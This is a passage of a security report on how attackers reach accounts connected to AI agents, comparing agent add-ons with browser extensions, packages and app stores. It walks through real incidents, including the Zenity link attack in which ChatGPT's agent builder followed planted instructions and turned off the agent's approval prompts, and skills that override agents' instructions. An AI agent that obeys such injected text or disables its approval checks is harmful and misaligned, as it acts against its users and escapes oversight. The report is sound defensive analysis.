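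1. The application sends the user's browser to the service that holds the account, with a list of the permissions it wants.
2. The service checks who the user is, perhaps with a second login factor, and shows a consent screen that lists the permissions.
3. If the user agrees, the service issues a temporary code, which the application exchanges for an access token.
4. The application sends the token with each request, and the service checks that the token is valid and covers the request.
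5. When the access token expires, the application uses a refresh token to get a new one without asking the user again.
6. The grant ends when the user or the service revokes it, or when the refresh token expires.

A token's scope is the set of permissions attached to it. For example, a token for a user's Google calendar does not give access to that user's contacts. Google advises developers to request each permission only when the user needs it, such as when they press a button to add a calendar event. This is harder for an agent, because its supplier can't predict what users will ask for, and the user may not be there to approve a request later. Requesting every permission at the start avoids this problem but makes a stolen token much more useful to an attacker.

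Some services issue access tokens that also require a second credential from the application, but the draft standard leaves such tokens to extensions. A refresh token often needs the application's secret too. This requirement may not help if a thief breaks into the supplier's servers, where both the token and the secret could be stored.

### Why a new password may not end a stolen grant

The application never used the password, so changing it doesn't necessarily affect the grant. The effect depends on the service and the token's scope.

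Changing a Google account's password revokes the access and refresh tokens of most applications that can read the user's mail, according to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*. Scripts built on Google's Apps Script platform are an exception, and some mail connections continue until their current access token expires, usually within an hour.

A grant that covers only the calendar survives, according to *Why do Google accounts with `calendar` scopes aren't turning invalid*, a help page from Nylas, which connects other companies' software to mail and calendar accounts. Google also cancels refresh tokens left unused for six months, according to Nylas' *Why has my Gmail account stopped or invalid?*, but a thief who keeps using a token would not reach that limit.

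A malicious application that an employee has approved in Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records, can keep its access after a password reset. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) warns that this kind of approval also bypasses multi-factor authentication and login monitoring. Because Salesforce itself issued the application's access token, the thief's activity can look like that of a trusted application. To end that access, the user or an administrator has to find the application in the account's settings and revoke its permission.

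### How agents concentrate access

Larkfield's agent needs access to four services, whereas an application that only adds events to a calendar needs one narrow grant. A company hosting agents for 1,000 such firms would hold 4,000 credentials. The flaw at Smithery was dangerous because of the same kind of concentration.

Attackers who use stolen credentials often go undetected. The security specialist Joshua Wright uses the term "authorization sprawl" for the way attackers move between systems using a legitimate user's existing access (Krebs on Security, 2025).

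An attacker can access connected accounts by stealing tokens from the agent's vendor, tricking a user, or exploiting a service that doesn't verify who is sending it commands. Known cases include both crimes and demonstrations.

| Case | How an outsider got in, or could have | Crime or demonstration | Known extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Stole tokens from the supplier of a chat agent | Crime | More than 700 organisations possibly affected; 22 companies had confirmed it by early September |
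| Context.ai and Vercel, disclosed April 2026 | Stole tokens from the supplier of an AI office tool | Crime | Possibly hundreds of the tool's users, and an undisclosed number of Vercel's customers |
| Fake Salesforce applications, from October 2024 | Persuaded employees to approve an application | Crime | Several large companies, with no total from the FBI |
| ChatGPT's workspace agent builder, disclosed July 2026 | Got an employee to click a link, then used grants the employee had already made | Demonstration | No known victims |
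| ServiceNow's CVE-2025-12420, disclosed January 2026 | Impersonated a user through a faulty identity check | Researcher's finding | No known victims |

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It connects to other services, typically Salesforce, to record the information it collects. Its owner, Salesloft, says it has more than 5,000 customers.

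Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, found that an intruder had access to a Salesloft GitHub account from March to June 2025, according to The Record's *Salesloft*. The intruder later got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' accounts. CyberScoop notes that Salesloft did not explain how the intruder got into either system or why the tokens were in the cloud environment.

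From 8 August to at least 18 August, the thief used the tokens to export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts. The tokens were valid, so the thief didn't have to deceive the chatbot or find a flaw in Salesforce. Larsen, Lin and colleagues think the main aim was to find more credentials (*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, 2025). The thief searched the stolen data for Amazon cloud keys, passwords and tokens for the data-storage service Snowflake.

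Much of the data came from support tickets, in which people asking for technical help sometimes include logs, tokens or passwords. Several affected companies told their customers to treat anything they had sent in a ticket as compromised. One victim was the Canadian investment service Wealthsimple, whose stolen data included customers' government IDs, account numbers and Social Insurance numbers. Wealthsimple said the thieves took no money.

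Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, which ended the thief's access to those accounts. Salesloft's alert that day asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not say that anyone had stolen the tokens. Google made the thefts public on 26 August. At that point, Salesloft still believed that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe.

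Two days later, Google confirmed that the thief had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail on 9 August in what Google called a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Only mailboxes connected to Drift were at risk, not others in the same organisation. Google revoked the tokens and disabled the connection, and Salesforce blocked Drift from its products, including Slack. Salesloft took Drift offline and restored the connection between its main platform and Salesforce in early September.

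It is less clear what else the thief could reach. Krebs on Security reports that the thief also stole tokens for Slack, Amazon's storage service, Microsoft's cloud and OpenAI. Larsen and colleagues confirm only the theft of Salesforce and email tokens. They told customers to treat every token connected to Drift as possibly compromised. That was sensible advice, but it does not prove that the thief took or used them all.

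The number of victims is uncertain too. Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* quotes Austin Larsen, one of the Google analysts, as saying Google knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. The Record later reported Larsen's figure as at least 700 victims. The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had confirmed by early September that the thefts affected them. The true number is probably well above 22, since many companies would not announce such a loss. Several that did were security firms, including Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks.

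Nobody has publicly established who was responsible. Members of a Telegram channel with about 40,000 subscribers repeatedly took credit, but Larsen said they seemed to know only what the press had reported.

### Context.ai and Vercel

Context.ai launched an AI office suite in June 2025. Its agents made documents, presentations and spreadsheets, and could act in a user's other accounts if the user allowed it. Vercel, the cloud company that runs skills.sh, was not a Context.ai customer, but at least one Vercel employee signed up for the suite with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

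Trend Micro traces the attack to an infostealer infection at Context.ai in about February 2026. In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment, hired the security firm CrowdStrike and told one customer. It also shut down the environment and the office suite.

Context.ai did not realise until April that the intruder had probably taken users' OAuth tokens as well. Its *Security Update* (2026) says it learned this partly from Vercel. According to the update, the theft took place before the shutdown, and closing a server does not cancel tokens already copied from it.

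The intruder used this access to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, then got into the employee's Vercel account and from there into Vercel's internal systems (Vercel, 2026). There, the intruder could read some of the customers' stored environment variables, which can include API keys and database passwords. Neither company has published exactly how a token for an office tool led to control of the employee's Vercel account.

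Vercel lets customers mark a variable as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading its value later. Customers had not marked the exposed variables this way. Vercel called them "non-sensitive" because of that setting, but some may have contained working credentials. Vercel told customers to replace any secrets in them and warned that deleting a project would not disable a stolen key.

Vercel first said that a limited subset of customers was affected, and later found a small number of additional accounts. It has not published a total. GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security firm Socket helped Vercel check its npm packages, and they found no tampering. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October 2026.

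Vercel says the incident began at Context.ai and might affect hundreds of that company's users in many organisations, while Context.ai says Vercel's own settings let an employee give an outside application such broad access. Both are probably right, and the attack needed both failures. Vercel also published the identifier of Context.ai's Google application so that administrators elsewhere could check their systems for it.

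### Tricking users into granting access

In consent phishing, a criminal persuades someone to approve a malicious application. The consent screen can be genuine and the victim may never reveal a password, as in the 2017 Google Docs worm.

The FBI describes a group that has used this method against Salesforce customers since October 2024. Its members called employees, pretended to be from IT support and talked them through approving an application. The application was often an altered version of Data Loader, Salesforce's tool for moving large amounts of data. The criminals registered their applications through Salesforce trial accounts, which made them harder to trace. Some victims received extortion emails, sometimes months after the theft.

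According to Krebs on Security, the companies affected by this campaign included Adidas, Allianz Life and Qantas. Google said the group had also got into one of its own corporate Salesforce accounts. These crimes didn't involve an AI agent, but a caller could plausibly use a request to connect a new agent as a pretext. Employees have become used to such requests, and a real agent may request permissions as broad as those a thief would want.

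A flaw in ChatGPT, which Zenity called AgentForger, made even the consent screen unnecessary. Workspace Agents, a ChatGPT feature for companies, let employees build agents that work in their connected accounts. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) describes how an outsider could misuse the feature with a link to ChatGPT's own website. When an employee clicked the link, the agent builder carried out the instructions it contained.

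This created a new agent that worked for the outsider under the employee's identity and could use every service the employee had connected, such as email, file storage, Slack or Teams. No new consent screen appeared because the employee had already approved those connections, according to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*. The builder also turned off the agent's approval prompts and scheduled the agent to keep checking for new instructions, so the outsider did not need a second click.

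In Zenity's demonstrations, the agent found a database password in Slack, found a file with employees' pay, and sent colleagues a link to a fake login page. The attack worked only on someone who was logged in to ChatGPT, could use Workspace Agents and had connected at least one service. Zenity says every organisation with such connections was exposed, but does not estimate how many there were.

Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, reported the flaw to OpenAI on 4 June 2026. OpenAI fixed it on 8 June by removing the link feature that made the attack possible, and Zenity published its findings on 23 July. *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports no known abuse.

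A second design problem, according to The Decoder, was that the instructions in the link could also change the settings meant to require human approval. Neither The Decoder nor Zenity reports that OpenAI changed this. If an outsider found another way to send instructions to the builder, the approval prompts might again offer little protection.

Changing the password would not have reliably stopped such an agent either. It could have disconnected a Google mailbox, but the agent would have remained in ChatGPT with its other connections. If the employee reconnected the mailbox, the agent might have regained access to it. The employee would have had to find the agent and delete it.

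### An identity check that accepted an email address

ServiceNow sells software that large companies use for their help desks and internal requests. Its AI agents can carry out some of those requests, so the software has to verify which employee made each one. A vulnerability in the software, CVE-2025-12420, let an outsider impersonate any user and do whatever that user was allowed to do.

Knowles (2026) reports in *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents* that an attacker needed only an employee's email address, not a password or token. If the address belonged to an administrator, the attacker could make an AI agent act with an administrator's permissions. Employees could not have prevented this by being careful, because the attack required no click or consent.

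Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni found the flaw and reported it in October 2025. ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts on 30 October and sent fixes to customers who run their own. It disclosed the flaw on 12 January 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026), which found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Customers who ran their own systems therefore had more than ten weeks to install the fix before the disclosure.

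NVD's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, lists ServiceNow's severity score of 9.3 out of 10. AppOmni said that nearly half of its Fortune 100 customers used the affected software.

ServiceNow classified the underlying weakness as running with unnecessary privileges. A faulty identity check does less damage if the agent behind it can only look up the status of a request. AppOmni had reported a related problem two months earlier, when it showed that attackers could use hostile text to misuse ServiceNow's agents under their default settings.

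### What one stolen grant opens at Larkfield

Suppose Google hosts Larkfield's mail, and its mail tool server runs on the supplier's computers. A thief breaks into those computers and copies Larkfield's tokens, along with everything needed to renew them. The owner's grant covers reading and sending mail in the company mailbox.

| Account | Does the mail grant open it? | What could change that |
|---|---|---|
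| Company mailbox | Yes, for reading and sending | A read-only grant would prevent sending |
| Employees' own mailboxes | No | An administrator may have approved the tool server for everyone |
| Calendar and stored files | No | The owner may have allowed everything on the consent screen |
| Code repository | No | Someone may have emailed a password or token for it |
| Cloud account | No | Someone may have emailed the key, or the account may allow a password reset by email alone |
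| Team chat | No | The chat service may send login links by email |
| Dental practices' own systems | No | A practice may trust a fraudulent message from Larkfield's real address |

The token opens only the mailbox, because Google issued it for mail. The repository, the cloud company and the chat service would all reject it. But a thief can use the mailbox to get into those accounts. The Drift thief searched support tickets for credentials, and a thief at Larkfield could likewise search years of correspondence with customers and suppliers. A second login factor on the cloud account might stop a password reset, but it would not stop someone who found a working key in an old message.

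The theft would be much worse if the owner had used a hosted agent and connected all four accounts to it. The thief could then copy all four credentials from one place, without having to find anything useful in the mail.

To end the theft, the owner should revoke the tool server's permission in her Google account. Changing her Google password would probably cancel this grant because it covers mail, but would not affect the repository token or the cloud key. She would then have to replace any credential that had ever passed through the mailbox and check for password resets she hadn't requested. She should not reconnect the tool server until its supplier has removed the intruder, who could otherwise copy the new token.

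## Comparison with browser extensions, package registries and app stores

By 2017, criminals were getting into mailboxes through a genuine consent screen, years before a firm like Larkfield could have connected an agent to its email. By then they had also put malware into browser extensions, software packages, phone apps and Word documents. The companies behind those platforms all added controls later, some within weeks and others after two decades.

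The table compares agent add-ons with three older kinds that people also find in public catalogues.

| | Chrome extensions | npm and PyPI packages | Android apps | Agent skills, plugins and tool servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may publish | Anyone with a developer account, after Google's checks | Anyone with an account | Anyone who registers with Google, after its checks; other markets set their own rules | On ClawHub, anyone with a GitHub account of a certain age |
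| What an add-on may do by default | What its declared permissions allow, mostly inside the browser | Anything the user's account can do | What its declared permissions allow; users approve sensitive ones separately | Usually anything the user's account can do, and it can also instruct the agent |
| How updates arrive | Automatically, with a prompt if the extension needs certain new permissions | With the next installation, unless the project fixes its versions | Automatically, by default | It varies; many tool servers fetch the newest version at each start |
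| How abuse is found | Review before publication, later scans, outside researchers | Scans of new releases, outside researchers | Scans in the store and on the phone, outside researchers | Scans on some registries, but mostly reports from security firms |
| How removal works | Google delists the extension and can disable installed copies | The registry deletes the release; installed copies remain | Google delists the app and can remove installed copies | The registry deletes the listing; installed copies and forks remain |

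Agent add-ons most resemble packages, because strangers can publish them with little or no prior review and the code runs with the user's rights. Google has much more control over extensions and apps, and in March 2011 it remotely deleted the DroidDream malware from people's phones. After the Paperclip attack, Vercel and GitHub took down the listings and repositories, but they could not remove the copies on users' disks.

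### Browser extensions

*Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues, 2015), a study by Google staff, identified 9,523 malicious extensions, nearly 10% of everything developers had submitted to the Chrome Web Store. Google removed half of them within 25 minutes of their creation. Fewer than 100 escaped immediate detection, but they infected more than 50 million users. The makers of malicious extensions mostly profited from web traffic and tracking, whereas ClawHavoc targeted passwords and wallets.

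In 2014 Google stopped Chrome on Windows from installing extensions that were not in its store, which gave it a chance to check each one, but malicious extensions remained a problem. *Malicious Browser Extensions at Scale* (DeKoven, Savage and colleagues, 2017) reported that Facebook had identified more than 1,700 of them in six weeks. That figure counts extensions separately if their text differed, so many may have been variants of the same few programs.

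Google now vets every new extension before publication, but harmful ones still get through, according to *It's not Easy* (2025). In 2020, Google removed more than 500 malicious extensions after a tip from an outside researcher (Naked Security, *Google pulls 500 malicious Chrome extensions after researcher tip-off*). *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) found that "security-noteworthy" extensions stay in the store for years and affect almost 350 million users. That category includes extensions with careless flaws as well as malicious ones, so the figure is not a count of malware victims.

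Reviewing extensions before publication is less useful when an attacker takes over one that people already trust. On 24 December 2024, an employee of the security company Cyberhaven received an email that looked like a policy warning from the Chrome Web Store. The link led to a real Google consent screen for an application called "Privacy Policy Extension". The employee approved it, which gave the attacker permission to publish Cyberhaven's extension. The employee's account had multi-factor authentication, but no prompt for a second factor appeared.

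The attacker's version passed Google's review and was available for about 25 hours. During that time, Chrome automatically installed it in running browsers, where it sent cookies and other login data to the attacker. Cyberhaven had around 400,000 users. Researchers then linked more than 30 other extensions to the same or related campaigns. Those extensions had about 2.6 million users in total, though not all users would have received a malicious version. The Trust Wallet theft a year later also began with stolen publishing access.

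### Package registries

Most early attackers on package registries relied on programmers mistyping package names. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) analysed 174 malicious packages published on npm, PyPI and RubyGems between 2015 and 2019. Of these, 61% were typosquats, whose names typically differed from their targets' by a single character. 55% mainly stole data, and 56% ran as soon as someone installed them.

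Attackers commonly uploaded malicious packages in bulk before ClawHavoc, whose hundreds of near-identical skills follow the same pattern. Ohm and colleagues linked 90% of the malicious packages they studied to at least one other through shared code or dependencies. The largest group had 36 packages, which its author uploaded in two bursts of 15 and 30 minutes.

Malicious packages were first publicly reported an average of 209 days after publication. The median was 67 days, as a few packages that survived for years raised the average. Ohm and colleagues knew of 469 malicious packages but could get the code of only 174, often from mirrors and archives. Packages that survived longer probably left more copies behind, so the true delay may have been shorter.

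Other attackers took over packages that people already used. In 2018 someone became the maintainer of event-stream, an npm package with 1.5 million downloads a week, by asking its developer for the job. The new maintainer then added code that targeted cryptocurrency wallets, so a scan of the package before the handover would not have found it.

npm had received a warning about something worse. In January 2016 the researcher Sam Saccone told the company that a malicious package could spread by itself, using the accounts of developers who installed it to infect their own packages. CERT/CC's *npm fails to restrict the actions of malicious npm packages* (2016) made the warning public that March. The danger came from install scripts, which are programs that a package can run during installation, combined with automatic updates and logins that never expired.

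npm replied that these scripts were intrinsic to how it worked and that it had "decided not to disable this feature". Its plan was to halt publishing once it noticed a worm, then withdraw the infected packages. npm's *Package install scripts vulnerability* told users that the company could not guarantee that packages were safe.

GitHub, which owns the npm package registry, learned of a worm called Shai-Hulud on 14 September 2025. The worm spread through stolen maintainer accounts and install scripts, and it searched for GitHub tokens and cloud keys. CISA reported more than 500 compromised packages in *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025). GitHub says in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) that it removed the packages and blocked new uploads that contained traces of the worm.

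The clean-up was roughly what npm had promised in 2016, but the credentials had already been stolen. After the first wave, Cullen, writing for CERT/CC, again advised users to turn off install scripts where they could. The second wave, which the security firm Fortinet says began on 24 November, collected secrets from 6,943 machines.

npm version 12, which GitHub released on 8 July 2026, turns install scripts off by default, according to *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (Gooding, 2026). Users now have to approve a dependency's script before it can run. The change came more than ten years after the public warning but less than ten months after the first Shai-Hulud attack. npm could clearly have made it earlier, because pnpm, a rival program for installing the same packages, did so in January 2025, according to the blogger Robert.

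GitHub has also made stolen credentials less useful. Since May 2026, maintainers have been able to hold every new release until a person approves it with a second login factor. The Hacker News (2026) reports that from January 2027, npm tokens that skip the second factor will no longer be able to publish directly. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, now waits three days before proposing a routine new version.

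GitHub has not published figures showing how much these measures reduced attacks, and the older evidence suggests attackers will adapt. Ohm and colleagues found that all the malicious packages from RubyGems, which they describe as having no equivalent install step, ran their malicious code only when a program used them. In April 2023, PyPI introduced trusted publishing, which gives a build system a short-lived credential instead of a stored token. It has also required a second login factor since January 2024. TeamPCP still published malicious LiteLLM releases there in March 2026 with stolen credentials.

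### Android app markets

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *Hey, You, Get Off of My Market*, collected 204,040 free apps from five Android markets in May and June 2011. In Google's official market, 32 of 153,002 apps were malicious, or 0.02%. The four alternative markets had 179 malicious apps among 51,038, with rates from 0.20% to 0.47%. Even the lowest of these rates was about ten times that of the official market.

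The official market had few barriers and no vetting at the time, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Three-paper Thursday*, so strict admission rules cannot explain the difference. Faster removal may partly explain it. In a 2014 study, Lindorfer, Volanis and colleagues followed more than 20,000 apps across 16 markets and found that the most established markets deleted new malware within tens of days, while others did not react at all. Malware builds up in a market that never deletes it, even if criminals upload no more there than elsewhere.

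Android also made the researchers' search easier, because every app had to declare its permissions. To find malware that secretly sent expensive text messages and hid the replies, Zhou and colleagues first selected apps that could both send and receive texts, which were 1.75% of the collection. They also looked for apps that loaded code from outside their own package. Only 0.58% did, mostly because of advertising software. Neither filter works as well for skills, which have no binding list of permissions and often fetch outside material for good reasons.

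Google announced automatic scanning of its Android app store in February 2012 and said that potentially malicious downloads had fallen by 40% between the first and second halves of 2011. In October 2015, Android 6.0 began asking users to approve sensitive permissions one at a time, when an app needed them. In its security report for 2018, Google said it had found potentially harmful apps on 0.08% of devices that used only its store, compared with 0.68% of those that also installed apps from elsewhere. These are Google's own numbers, and the store's checks probably don't account for the whole gap, because people who install apps from elsewhere may take more risks in general.

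### Office macros and the Google Docs worm

A macro is a small program stored inside a document. In March 1999 the Melissa virus, a macro in a Word file, emailed itself to the first 50 people in the victim's address book. For the next two decades, Microsoft's main protection for most users was a warning that they could dismiss. Criminals added instructions to their documents to dismiss the warning, usually claiming that the text would not display properly otherwise. ClawHavoc's fake setup instructions worked in much the same way.

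Microsoft announced in February 2022 that Office would block macros in files from the internet by default. It paused the change in July after customers complained, then resumed it within weeks. The security firm Proofpoint found that criminals' use of attachments with macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022, while their use of disk images and shortcut files rose sharply. Much of the fall came before the new default reached most users. Attackers may have changed methods because of the announcement or an earlier restriction on old Excel macros.

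The Google Docs worm of 3 May 2017 spread without installing a program on victims' computers. People received an invitation to open a document, apparently from someone they knew. The link led to a real Google consent screen, where an application named "Google Docs" requested permission to manage their mail and contacts. If they agreed, it sent the same invitation to their contacts. In 2011, the developer André DeMarre had described this kind of impersonation to the group that maintains the OAuth standard.

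Google stopped the worm in about an hour by disabling the application and the accounts behind it. It said the worm affected fewer than 0.1% of Gmail users, which could mean up to a million people. Within days it tightened its review of applications that request user data, and in July it added a warning screen for unverified ones. No OAuth worm of that size is publicly known to have occurred since. Seven years later, however, the Cyberhaven employee still approved a malicious application on a genuine Google screen.

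Google added its warning screen in about two months, but npm took ten years to turn off install scripts, and Microsoft took 23 years after Melissa to block macros in files from the internet. One likely reason for the difference is that Google's control interrupted less legitimate work. Few honest developers needed to call their application "Google Docs", but many packages needed install scripts and many offices relied on macros. Skills are closer to macros, because people often install a skill so that it can run commands for them.

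### Whether agents make this a new kind of problem

Liu and colleagues, who confirmed 157 malicious skills, see much of the threat as a familiar supply-chain problem. They describe skills that download and run outside code as the direct counterpart of typosquatting and similar attacks on npm and PyPI, and say that credential theft also follows the same pattern. Of the 157 skills, 110 (70.1%) told the agent to run outside code without also trying to override its instructions. But Liu and colleagues argue that attacks written in ordinary sentences have no equivalent in package managers, which don't interpret documentation as instructions.

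Li and colleagues go further and consider this a different kind of problem. They trace the most severe threats to three properties of skills: nothing separates instructions from data, a single approval lasts indefinitely, and nothing enforces a skill's stated requirements. They conclude that incremental fixes alone cannot solve any of these.

Two of those properties already existed in npm packages, which get lasting access from a single decision to install them and never have to declare which files they will read. They look new in Li and colleagues' analysis because it compares skills with ChatGPT Plugins and MCP, which had stricter designs in some respects. The lack of a boundary between instructions and data is more likely to be new. Office documents also mixed content with programs, but Office can identify a macro and disable it while still showing the text. An agent runtime cannot identify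 and disable one harmful sentence in a page of useful instructions.

The recorded crimes mostly used methods that also work without an AI agent. ClawHavoc's victims could have followed the same fake setup steps on their own, and the poisoned LiteLLM releases ran whenever Python started. FakeGit's operators had used the same method for years before presenting some of their bait as skills. Liu and colleagues argue that writing a malicious skill is closer to writing a phishing email than an exploit, which lowers the barrier for attackers. That may be true, but typosquatting on npm did not require an exploit either, and ClawHavoc's operators still used conventional malware that anyone could rent.

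A smaller group of attacks depends on the agent. Liu and colleagues found 16 skills (10.2%) that tried to override the agent's instructions without running outside code, and another eight that tried to override them and also ran outside code. One of their examples prohibited the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions. The hostile issue title at Cline would also have been harmless without an agent to read and obey it.

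The evidence that agents choose malicious software is weaker. In Island's tests, agents recommended malicious repositories but left the installation to the user. But in the experiment with unclaimed names in companies' documentation, agents installed the researchers' packages on real corporate machines. A programmer could have copied the same wrong name from the documentation, though a person might have noticed that the package was brand new. PromptMink's operators wrote package descriptions to attract coding agents, so at least one criminal group thinks it is worth trying to influence which packages agents choose.

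For now, the supply-chain explanation fits most of the known thefts. Li and colleagues identify a real difference, but criminals have so far exploited it less. They may have done so more often than the record shows, because attacks that work through the agent are harder to notice.

### Skills and the browser extensions of 2012

Liu and colleagues also say that malicious skills resemble browser extensions "circa 2012", about two years before advanced attackers began to target extensions at scale. They conclude that platforms have limited time to build defences.

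Liu and colleagues base the comparison on how they graded the 157 skills. Basic skills had one or two kinds of problem and hid nothing. Advanced skills had at least five kinds, used evasion techniques and had undocumented functions. The rest, 77.7% of the skills, counted as intermediate. Liu and colleagues say extensions had a similar distribution around 2012, but they give no figures for extensions graded this way. They cite a 2022 paper by Eriksson, Picazo-Sanchez and Sabelfeld, which they describe in their reference list as having found 4,410 extensions that stole search queries. That finding is weak evidence of how sophisticated extensions were ten years earlier.

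The distribution for skills is also less informative than it looks, because one actor made 85 of the 157 from a template. If all 85 were intermediate, only 37 of the other 72 skills (51%) would be. Liu and colleagues' definitions guarantee that concealment increases from one level to the next, yet they cite this increase as support for their grades. They found undocumented functions in none of the basic skills and all of the advanced ones.

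They also compare skills with Android malware. The typical malicious skill covered three of six stages of an attack, such as stealing credentials and sending them out, and they say Android malware took years to reach a similar range. They attribute this to skills starting with the user's full rights, which spares the attacker the difficulty of breaking out of a sandbox. If they are right, the range reflects a permissive platform more than fast-improving criminals, and it cannot be used to estimate the ecosystem's age.

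The two-year forecast also conflicts with Liu and colleagues' claim elsewhere that state-sponsored spies had already used skills as a weapon, in a campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. If that were right, advanced attackers would have arrived before the period in which Liu and colleagues say platforms can still prepare. But Anthropic describes spies who used Claude Code to attack other organisations, which is different from planting malicious add-ons for agent users to install. Liu and colleagues' advice to build defences early is sensible even without the date.

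### What a fair comparison of malicious shares would need

Published shares for different platforms look comparable until one checks what each is a share of.

| Platform and period | Malicious share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome Web Store, three years to 2015 | Nearly 10% | Extensions submitted, including those Google removed within minutes |
| Official Android Market, May–June 2011 | 0.02% | Free apps on offer |
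| Four alternative Android markets, May–June 2011 | 0.20–0.47% | Free apps on offer |
| npm, 2026 | Hundreds a day among more than 30,000 | Packages published |
| Two skill catalogues, January 2026 | 0.16% | Skills listed |
| ClawHub, early February 2026 | 11.9% | Skills listed during one mass-upload campaign |

The Chrome figure includes thousands of extensions that almost nobody had time to install, so it isn't directly comparable with the skill catalogues' figure, which is about one-sixtieth as high. The npm figure, which comes from GitHub, also describes new uploads. If "hundreds" means between 200 and 900, the share is roughly 0.7% to 3%. A fair comparison would use either submissions or current listings for both platforms.

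The most closely comparable studies are Zhou and colleagues' study of Android apps and Liu and colleagues' count of malicious skills. Both teams searched current listings for suspicious features, ran the candidates and confirmed the results by hand. Malicious skills were about eight times as common as malicious apps in the official Android Market, but slightly less common than malicious apps in any of the alternative markets. The alternative markets are probably the better comparison, because neither skill catalogue had central vetting.

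Even this comparison is rough. Zhou and colleagues started with ten known malware families and two tests for unknown ones, while Liu and colleagues used 14 patterns of suspicious behaviour, so either team could have missed more than the other. A better study would plant known malicious samples in both collections, measure how many each method caught, and adjust the totals. It would also need one definition of "malicious" and one rule for counting copies, such as the 85 skills from one template.

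The share of installations that were malicious at the time would be more useful to users. In the Chrome data, about 1% of the malicious extensions caused more than 50 million infections, so a registry could remove nearly all its malware and still expose many people. This share can't be calculated for skills from the Paperclip counters on skills.sh, because they provide neither install counts that exclude repeats and automated downloads nor the dates on which each skill was harmful.

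## Defences and how well they have worked

Some malicious add-ons and hostile emails will get through, so Larkfield needs measures that limit the damage. Researchers have tested some of these measures, mainly approval prompts and designs meant to resist prompt injection. The best evidence on signing, private registries and short-lived credentials comes from working out which past attacks they would have stopped.

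### Narrow permissions and sandboxes

An attacker who takes over an agent gets the agent's access, so narrowing that access limits the damage from almost any attack. But it stops the agent from doing work that nobody anticipated. Someone also has to decide what access each task needs, and a busy employee may choose "Allow All" instead, as one did at Vercel.

Narrow permissions help less when the task requires a permission that can be misused. An agent that has to send email, for example, can still send it to the wrong person. Progent, a research system, checks each tool call against detailed permissions. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested it on AgentDojo, a standard set of 97 office, banking and travel tasks that researchers can combine with hostile instructions. With Progent in place, at least 20 of 629 attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 59 of the 97 ordinary tasks.

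A well-configured sandbox would give an infostealer few keys to steal and block it from sending them out. It would have limited the Paperclip and TrojanPony malware when an agent ran it, but not ClawHavoc, whose victims installed the fake prerequisite themselves. A sandbox also does little to protect a mailbox that the agent is allowed to use.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. Sandboxing also lets an agent act inside the sandbox without asking permission, and Anthropic reported in October 2025 that this had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its own use. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that letting the agent act without asking is safe only if the user has configured the sandbox correctly.

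### Short-lived credentials outside the model's reach

An agent can use a credential without the model receiving it. The model requests an action, and a separate program adds the credential and contacts the service. A prompt injection can't make the model reveal a credential it never received. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a similar approach to saved passwords in Google's browser. Chrome's agent can request to sign in to a site, and Chrome asks the user to confirm, but the model has no direct access to the password.

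Hiding a key doesn't stop an attacker from misusing it through the agent, or protect it from malware that can read the program holding it, so the key should also expire quickly. Almost all of the years-old leaked keys that GitGuardian retested would have been useless if they had expired after an hour. Trust Wallet's attacker used a publishing key about a month after it was probably stolen, well beyond such a limit.

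Short lifetimes for access tokens help less if a thief also gets a refresh token and can renew the access. Some services offer only long-lived keys, which the owner has to replace by hand.

### Verified publishers, signatures and private registries

A digital signature shows who published an add-on and whether anyone has changed it since. Sigstore, a free signing system that PyPI and npm support, issues certificates that expire quickly, so a publisher has no permanent signing key to lose. It also records each signature in a public log. In August 2026 the software company Red Hat, which sells signing tools, wrote that Claude Code's plugin marketplace had no central vetting, code signing or sandboxing.

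Publisher checks would have helped against impersonators. A registry that verified company names could have shown that postmark-mcp did not come from Postmark and that the look-alike Paperclip skills did not come from Paperclip. These checks would not have stopped the malicious version of Amazon Q, which Amazon published through its own release process. A verified publisher can also be dishonest, and strict identity checks would probably discourage some of the hobbyists who write useful add-ons.

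A private registry offers a company's staff only add-ons that the company has reviewed, usually pinned to one version. Employees and their agents can't install whatever a web search turns up. This restriction would have kept out FakeGit's repositories and most of the malicious skills on ClawHub. The company has to pay someone to review each add-on and each update. Even then, an approved skill that loads instructions from a web page can change without a new review, as AIR's experiment showed.

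### How CaMeL keeps untrusted text from choosing actions

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues note in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) that filters which only try to recognise hostile text have proved fragile under adaptive testing, in which attackers keep revising their text to get past the defence.

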